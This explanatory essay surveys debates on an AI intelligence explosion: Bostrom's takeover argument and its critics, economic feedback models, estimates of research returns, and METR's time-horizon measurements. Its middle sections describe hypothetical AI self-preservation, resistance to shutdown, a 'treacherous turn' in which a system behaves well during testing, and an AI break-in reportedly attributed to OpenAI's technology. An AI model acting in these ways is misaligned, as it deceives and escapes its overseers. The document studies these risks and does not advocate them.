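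Thorstad's most technical objection is to the 18-month illustration. He argues that the effort put into improving chips rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than staying constant. He concludes that recalcitrance rose, and that Bostrom's own model would not even produce exponential growth.

The eighteen-fold rise in research effort weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, not for one more doubling. If transistors are the unit, the effort needed for each one fell more than 100,000-fold, because the number added each year rose about two-million-fold in that period while research effort rose eighteen-fold. This fall is only a little slower than the one Bostrom assumes. In his illustration, it would move the point at which intelligence becomes infinite from 18 months to about 23.

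Thorstad's point about measurement is much more damaging. If AI performance rises by equal amounts each year, as chess ratings did, while transistor counts double, then an eighteen-fold increase in effort produced the same yearly gain, and recalcitrance rose eighteen-fold. The same history thus shows recalcitrance falling or rising depending on the unit of intelligence, and Bostrom doesn't provide one. As a reading-group member put it, "In order to model intelligence explosion, we need to be able to measure intelligence."

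Bostrom's defenders can also reply that optimisation power might grow faster than intelligence, because people can copy an AI system and a more capable system attracts more money to run copies. Suppose a system becomes twice as good at research, and its owners respond by running twice as many copies. If all the copies are useful, optimisation power quadruples, which makes a equal to 2. Growth would then still accelerate as long as recalcitrance rose more slowly than intelligence. An explosion could therefore happen even if ideas get harder to find, but this reply assumes that enough chips are available and that additional copies keep helping. Thorstad has shown that Bostrom lacks evidence for a sustained explosion, but he has not shown that recalcitrance would rise fast enough to prevent one.

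### From intelligence to power

A very intelligent machine is dangerous only if it can affect the world. Bostrom begins by comparing humans with gorillas. Humans are physically weaker but slightly better at general reasoning, and that advantage grew over generations through language, technology and social organisation. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and he argues that the fate of humans would similarly depend on a superintelligence.

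Bostrom argues that in a fast or moderate takeoff, the leading project could go from a small lead to superintelligence before the others catch up. If several projects advance slowly, rivals can copy one another's methods and none of them gets far ahead. He calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The leader could use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. He argues that a superintelligence could get there through "cognitive superpowers", or skills at strategically important tasks.

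Bostrom expects the default outcome to be dangerous because of two claims about motives. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a machine kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own intelligence, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to resist being switched off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and to seek control of materials that people need.

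Testing might not reveal that a system has harmful goals. While it is weak, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, because its makers would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. Its behaviour could change once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". He thinks that people "will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. Controlling a superintelligence looks quite difficult to him, but he doesn't claim that disaster is certain, since people could in principle build one that protects human values.

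Thorstad points out that doubts about the explosion also weaken the later steps of the argument. If superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete, and society has time to learn and respond. If the systems are less powerful, anyone arguing for existential risk has to show how they could cause a permanent catastrophe rather than a financial crash or a misfired weapon. Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of destroying humanity's potential. Some later writers have argued for existential risk without assuming an explosion, based on more ordinary AI abilities such as hacking, raising money and social influence. Thorstad welcomes this but thinks they haven't shown in enough detail how these abilities would together cause a catastrophe.

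Their approach makes the conclusion less dependent on speed. Many systems that improved slowly could still gain control of important institutions if people kept handing them decisions. But that loss of control would be gradual and spread across many machines, so people would have more opportunities to intervene than in a sudden takeover by one.

### Goertzel on possibility and likelihood

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and chairman of the software company Novamente, agrees with Bostrom about how quickly superhuman AI could follow human-level AI but disagrees about how dangerous it would be. In *Superintelligence*, a review that shares the book's main title, Goertzel (2015) expects the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI to last years rather than decades, and significantly less than the 16 years implied by Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.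 He also accepts that superhuman machines could differ from Einstein far more than Einstein differs from the village idiot, a comparison that both Yudkowsky and Bostrom use.

He mainly objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky present possible outcomes as likely ones. Their formal arguments show that the worst cases would be extremely bad, but in informal discussion they often write as if they had also shown that these cases are probable. Even if a superintelligence could have any goal, it doesn't follow that we know which goals engineers would give it. The number of possible dangerous minds is weak evidence of how often people would build one, just as the number of possible bridges that collapse is weak evidence about the bridges engineers build.

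Bostrom can answer that small probabilities matter when the stakes are this high. As Goertzel himself describes the reasoning, if there is even a 1 percent chance that human-level AI is near, and it would very likely lead to terrible outcomes, then the risk deserves attention. The weak point is the claim that terrible outcomes are "very likely". If the chance of disaster after human-level AI is 90 percent, the combined risk is 0.9 percent, but if it is 1 percent, the combined risk is only 0.01 percent. High stakes can justify caution in either case, but they are not evidence for either estimate.

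Goertzel also argues that Bostrom treats the dangers of one type of AI as dangers of AI in general. Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture a system that maximises a reward, and they worry that the reward may be foolish. Goertzel prefers a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as open-ended self-organisation in close contact with a changing environment. Such a system would revise its aims as it developed, so it might never pursue only a single goal such as making paperclips.

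This objection weakens the argument less than it seems to. Instrumental convergence requires only that a system pursue goals over time, because almost any such goal is easier to achieve if the system continues to exist and has resources. Reward maximisation makes the problem more severe but isn't required. A system that changes its own aims isn't obviously safer either, because its makers would have even less idea what its aims will be later. Goertzel shows that the paperclip maximiser is a poor model of AI in general, but his alternative makes the future less predictable and doesn't ensure that it will be good.

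### Capability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the step from intelligence to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they reject both utopian and dystopian views that treat AI as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They intend "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

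Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes in their argument about speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an AI code editor. In diffusion, people adopt the products and change how they work to suit them. Each process runs at its own pace, and they argue that diffusion can lag behind technical capability by decades in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. However well a new system scores on tests, a hospital still has to check that it is reliable, satisfy regulators, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for errors. Narayanan also stresses, in slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, that tests of models don't show whether products built on them are useful.

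Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see the danger differently. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, treats the essay's comparison of two causal chains as the core of the disagreement. In the superintelligence view, greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, so safety depends on keeping control of the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people decide how much power a capable system gets, so institutions, incentives and regulation can interrupt the chain before anyone has to control a superintelligence. The Carnegie Endowment, summarising a podcast with Kapoor, writes that even capable systems "require human and institutional choices to wield real-world power".

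The distinction corrects a weakness in the gorilla analogy. Humans gained power over gorillas through tools and institutions accumulated over thousands of years, not just by being clever. A machine with excellent plans would still need money, equipment, access and people or robots to carry them out. If its owners limited these, its intelligence alone would not give it control of the world.

Critics reply that people have strong reasons to grant the access. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* presents the view that profit and the race between the United States and China will speed up adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that tests can mislead and that cautious fields adopt technology slowly, but argues that the essay still understates AI's impact. Another response, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. People moved to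 mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but it isn't clear what work would be left for them if machines took over mental work too.

None of these replies shows that hospitals or courts will adopt AI quickly. The more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion might not depend on adoption by such institutions. An AI company can use its own systems to write code and run experiments without a medical regulator's approval. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects on most people's lives, but the company's systems could continue to improve in the meantime. Bostrom's takeover scenario would bypass ordinary adoption because the machine would gain access to computers by breaking into them.

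The break-in that preceded Sam Altman's claim in July 2026 offers limited support for this worry, since the firm that OpenAI's technology reportedly hacked hadn't chosen to give it access. But OpenAI had supplied the system and the computing power, and one break-in falls far short of lasting control over institutions. The case suggests that capability can lead to power more easily than Narayanan and Kapoor imply, but that people still control much of what a system needs to keep operating.

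Their view is more convincing as a forecast of how fast the wider economy will change than as an argument that superintelligence couldn't arrive soon, because a technology can be invented quickly and still spread slowly.

### How Bostrom's view of timing has moved

In 2014, Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI was near, or that anyone could predict precisely when it might come. He thought superintelligence was "somewhat likely" to arrive sometime in the twenty-first century. He also warned that many of the book's points were probably wrong, but thought the usual alternative, ignoring the prospect for the time being, was substantially worse.

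Bostrom was unsure when human-level AI would arrive. He could believe it might be many decades away and still be confident that superintelligence would follow within months or a few years. Critics who called his book a prediction of imminent superintelligence would have misread it.

Bostrom writes on his home page that "the birth of superintelligence" is "presumably not very far off". The page is undated but lists awards from 2025. In its entry for his 2014 book, he complains that people could have used the years since to prepare but mostly spent them "on the couch munching potato chips". He adds that there is now some alarm, though it is unclear whether preparations can catch up. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considered what life would be like if technology solved humanity's main problems.

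*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper on when to launch such a system, also shows this change. Bostrom considers cases in which AGI becomes available after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. These are inputs to a model, not forecasts, and he notes that nobody can launch full AGI yet. Still, they are much shorter than the century-long horizon he used in 2014.

The paper is more guarded about speed than the book. It treats launch as a single event mainly to keep the model simple, and Bostrom allows in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through "a more continuous and distributed process" of advances and deployments. For many of the values Bostrom tries in his model, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly, often for months or a few years, before fully deploying it. Such a pause would be possible only if developers could keep the system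 under control while they studied it, which is easier to imagine in a gradual transition than in one that takes minutes or days. However, he hasn't withdrawn his earlier argument for a fast or moderate takeoff.

A gradual transition would also fit his comparison of the singularity to a fall into a black hole. The phrase "not very far off" gives neither a date nor a probability, so nobody could later say how many years off it was. Bostrom's change of mind is evidence that a careful writer on the subject finds recent progress significant, but there is still no measurement of recalcitrance.

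## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Economists who model the feedback loop break Bostrom's recalcitrance down into quantities they can try to estimate. Most of their models reduce to the growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability and p is the feedback exponent. Here dA/dt is the capability added per year. Dividing it by A gives the percentage growth rate, or pace of progress, which is proportional to A^(p − 1).

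The pace therefore stays constant if p is 1. If p is between 0 and 1, capability still grows without limit, but the pace falls. If p is above 1, every gain raises the pace, so capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

The figures below are illustrative, not forecasts. Capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| Feedback exponent p | Pace of progress | Capability reaches infinity |
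|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | halves after about 4.6 years | never |
| 1 | stays at threefold a year | never |
| 1.2 | is ten times faster after about 4.1 years | after about 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | is ten times faster after about 1.6 years | after about 1.8 years |

A small change in p moves the dates by years. It also changes the range of capability over which the equation has to stay accurate. Capability has to rise 100-fold before the pace is ten times faster if p is 1.5, but 100,000-fold if p is 1.2, and p may well change over that larger range.

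The infinite value in the last column is a sign that the model has broken down. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Some factor the equation omits must limit growth before that date, but the equation could still describe the earlier years well.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in a whole economy:

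dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is its productivity. λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only about 41 percent, because researchers repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage gain each year.

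Human researchers don't multiply when technology improves, but AI researchers could. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Doubling A then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

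If the number of chips stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant, and we get the growth equation again with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the growing workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

In this version, the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent, so Ord calls it a "labour explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

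Many papers report λ/β, the returns to research effort, instead of the exponent p = 1 + λ − β. These papers write λ/β as r, while Ord uses r for p, so readers have to check which number an author means. Both have a threshold of 1, because both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the same λ/β can correspond to different values of p. For example, λ/β is 2 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3 and when λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, but p is 1.3 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. From the same threefold start, the pace would be ten times faster after 2.7 years in the first case and after 8.2 years in the second.

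### Ord's theorem on generation time

Developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. The growth equation leaves out this delay because it treats self-improvement as continuous, with every gain in capability speeding up research immediately. Ord therefore models progress in steps, each of which takes one generation time.

If the generation time is fixed, capability can grow extraordinarily fast but can't reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many steps fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Suppose each step adds the square of the current capability, which corresponds to p = 2. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same numbers would reach infinity by the end of the first step.

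Ord proves that when growth happens in steps, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone completes infinitely many steps.
- The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if capability is multiplied by 2^A at every step. But if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth step adds only 1/n to capability. Because the condition on the gains is easy to meet, whether a singularity occurs depends almost entirely on how fast the generation time shrinks.

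Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, meets both conditions. Two small changes to the example prevent the singularity.

| How long each doubling takes | Doublings after 4 years | Doublings after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on without limit | infinitely many | (the model has broken down) |
| The same, but never less than ¼ year | 5 | 29 |
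| 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on | 3 | 82 |

If each doubling takes at least three months, growth accelerates for a few years and then settles at a constant four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. After ten years, computers would be more than 500 million times faster. In the last row, the time per doubling shrinks towards zero and growth never stops accelerating, but the doubling times add up to infinity, so there is still no singularity.

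This is why Ord regards very fast growth without a singularity as the default. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough, so any minimum generation time prevents it. He thinks developers are very unlikely to get generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI better at research, so gains from them alone would soon run out.

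He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Progress would start at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI shortened the loop. It would then continue at a high but steady percentage rate once the loop could not get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

The theorem rules out much less than it may seem to. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year. A technological singularity, in the sense of a break in human history, doesn't require a mathematical singularity and could be just as disruptive without one.

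Ord also shows that people could learn little from watching the early stages. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and growth continued in this way, capability would stay finite at every date. Many readers of the economic models would nevertheless conclude from those first months that it was heading for infinity. Whether a singularity follows depends on the whole course of growth, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it.

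Ord's analysis partly answers Thorstad's complaint about measurement. Switching from a measure of capability to its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. However, some measures can become infinite simply because performance has reached its maximum, as an AI system's average time between mistakes would if the system got every task of a certain kind right. Ord warns that time horizons could likewise become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

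### Estimates of the returns to research effort

An automated workforce could be equivalent to millions of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up progress depends on r.

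The most cited estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), by two researchers associated with Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. If doubling research input doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with efficiency gains in three fields.

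The central estimates for the three fields range from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates. Each later doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

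The 17-month figure is much less certain than r itself. In Jones's model, λ is normally at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, so each researcher would be more productive in a larger group. The ratio of λ to β can also be estimated more reliably from the data than their separate values. If research input and efficiency both grew at constant rates in the past, many pairs of values with the same ratio fit equally well. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speedup then takes about 32 months.

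Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Counting papers on language models misses some of the work that improved them, because ideas move between fields. For example, residual connections, a standard part of today's language models, came in large part from research on computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

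As a check, they replaced paper counts with data from OpenAI since late 2022. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and training efficiency across the field about threefold. They estimate that computing power accounts for roughly two-thirds of the research input. With that weighting, output grew slightly more slowly than input on a logarithmic scale, which puts r at about 0.95. A different, equally reasonable measure of effort therefore moves the estimate below the threshold.

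Other biases could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on larger machines, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also exclude improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. And they measure the computing power needed to train a model, although the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one.

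Estimates by other researchers are similarly uncertain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, and its estimates of r run from 1 to 4. Ege Erdil and colleagues put r at 0.83 for chess programs. None of these figures comes from a period when AI did most of the research. Economists developed the underlying model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce many times in a few years.

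### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for running copies of themselves. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill assume, then under a standard economic formula, doubling the labour raises total effort by only about 26 percent, and the effective value of r falls to a third of its original value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. This calculation, which puts every central estimate below 1, appears in the same article as the widely quoted range of 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues leave computing power out of their 17-month calculation for simplicity.

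Whether this correction is right depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). For example, a clever researcher may learn as much from one small, well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten large ones. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

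Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per researcher, then computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. On this reading of the data, σ is 2.58, and an explosion is possible if r exceeds 1.

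The other reading takes account of the growing size of AI models. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments near the scale of the leading models, each experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many such experiments a company could afford, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

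The two opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company can run is constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. The new value is on the other side of the threshold, though within the margin of error, but Whitfill and Wu call the results of this check qualitatively similar.

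Even a real bottleneck might allow a large speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a version of the economists' formula in which σ is about 0.83. In that version, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year of progress would take about 12 days. That would easily count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. If σ were close to zero, the extra researchers would achieve almost nothing.

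A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either, because r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, not how fast it starts. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster overnight, and p is then 0.8. Progress would gradually slow, as a sceptic predicts, but in the earlier illustration, capability would have risen 32-fold by the time the pace had halved, after about five and a half months. The same gain would have taken more than three years at the old pace.

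### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Jones's model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the absurd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

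Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability here means, more narrowly, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves quickly, more and more AI systems have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves quickly, AI takes over more tasks but has to divide the same computing power among them. A software-driven explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough.

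The model expresses these requirements as two rates of return:

- efficiency returns = λη / β
- capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η (eta) is how strongly efficiency rises as AI technology improves, μ (mu) is how strongly the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks, and σ is how easily one research task can substitute for another. Both returns must exceed 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run.

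Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. Capability returns look much higher, at 3.45, but their interval of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes values below 1.

The capability figure depends on a long chain of assumptions. It starts from time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Tadepalli credits 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. A further assumption is that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Under that assumption, the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests imply that each doubling of the horizon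 would automate about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. But a short task, such as deciding which of two ideas to pursue, can be hard for AI for reasons unrelated to its length.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values at random from the plausible range of each input. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of them, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent reflects how widely published estimates vary, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of cases, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck. Estimates also disagree most about efficiency, by a factor of about ten.

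The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and including that bottleneck could only make an explosion rarer. It also represents an AI system's having better research judgement than any human only as greater efficiency. Giving such judgement a larger role might produce more explosions. Finally, Tadepalli's model always leaves some work for humans, so it can't describe what would happen after full automation.

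### How Chan and colleagues weigh the evidence

The September 2026 paper by Chan and 21 co-authors is the broadest assessment so far. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The paper covers the main obstacles one at a time.

| Obstacle | Their assessment | What it rests on |
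|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | would not prevent an explosion | estimates of r from limited data and simplified models |
| Computing power for experiments | mixed evidence | Whitfill and Wu's work, and uncertainty about how large experiments must be |
| Training data | depends on the field | a projected shortage of internet data, and success with data that AI generates |
| Tasks that resist automation | need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough | a theoretical model, with no data on which tasks these are |
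| Slow processes such as training runs | unknown | no direct evidence |

They report that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can instead learn from their own successful attempts. This may largely work for AI research too, since a system can change some code and quickly see whether performance improves. It may not work in biology, where experiments are slow and expensive. An explosion could therefore leave AI far ahead of humans in some fields but much less so in others.

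Long training runs limit how short the generation time can become. But developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway to a software-driven intelligence explosion" that fits the existing evidence. They give no probability, and a pathway can be coherent and fit the evidence without being likely. Citing Tom Cunningham and colleagues, they add that the feedback is not yet strong enough for such an explosion but is probably getting close.

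The assessment's main weakness is that it treats the obstacles separately. Diminishing returns look surmountable only if computing power for experiments isn't a serious constraint, because Ho and Whitfill's correction for computing power brings all their central estimates of r below 1. The evidence that diminishing returns can be overcome therefore can't be stronger than the evidence that computing power won't be a bottleneck, which Chan and colleagues call mixed. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Parker Whitfill co-wrote both the main estimates of r and the study of the compute bottleneck, and two of Chan's co-authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, wrote Forethought's report on the returns to research. The authors from AI companies know the work at first hand, but their employers have a commercial interest in how people see its prospects.

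Better data could narrow the range considerably. Companies could disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which Chan and colleagues want governments to require. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software. But testing whether a discovery still works at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted Ho and Whitfill's article, doubted that such experiments would reveal much. The commenter would rather study the tasks that AI has to take over, and whether AI systems are getting better at learning from few examples and at learning as they work.

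## Tests of how well AI systems do AI research

For software alone to drive an intelligence explosion, AI systems would have to write and debug code, run experiments, choose what to study and judge what the results mean. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of this work under controlled conditions. The systems have improved very quickly at tasks that a computer can score, but there is much less evidence about how well they do research that people have to judge.

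### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses the performance of an AI system in human working time. METR, the non-profit whose measurements Tadepalli used, publishes the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
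2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The curve, which METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its own methods, can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

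Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β (beta, unrelated to the β in Jones's model) measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed at about 81 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks.

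A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the system can do, not how long it can work alone. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks near a system's horizon, rather than being 50% for each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

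| System | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 hours |
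| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |

METR (2026) published the figures in the first three rows in January. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied the others from METR's data file in October, after METR had corrected a statistical mistake and lowered its recent values by up to 20 percent.

The horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Even if the figure for Opus 4.6 were four times too high, the growth would still be about fifty-fold. The pace of growth is less certain, partly because it depends on which tasks METR uses. METR's January figures look like acceleration, with a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut the one for an early version of GPT-4 by 35 percent. With the old tasks, the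 doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89.

A company that wants to delegate work without checking every result needs a success rate above 50 percent. According to Metavert, the 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and about three hours for the early Mythos Preview. METR can't measure a 99 percent horizon without many more tasks, since a few faulty tasks would ruin the result.

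### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. So the result for the strongest systems depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on a few tasks.

The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its analysis, about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too long than too short, which would inflate the time horizons of the best systems.

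Because of the shape of the curve METR fits, a model that performs better can get a shorter horizon. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks.

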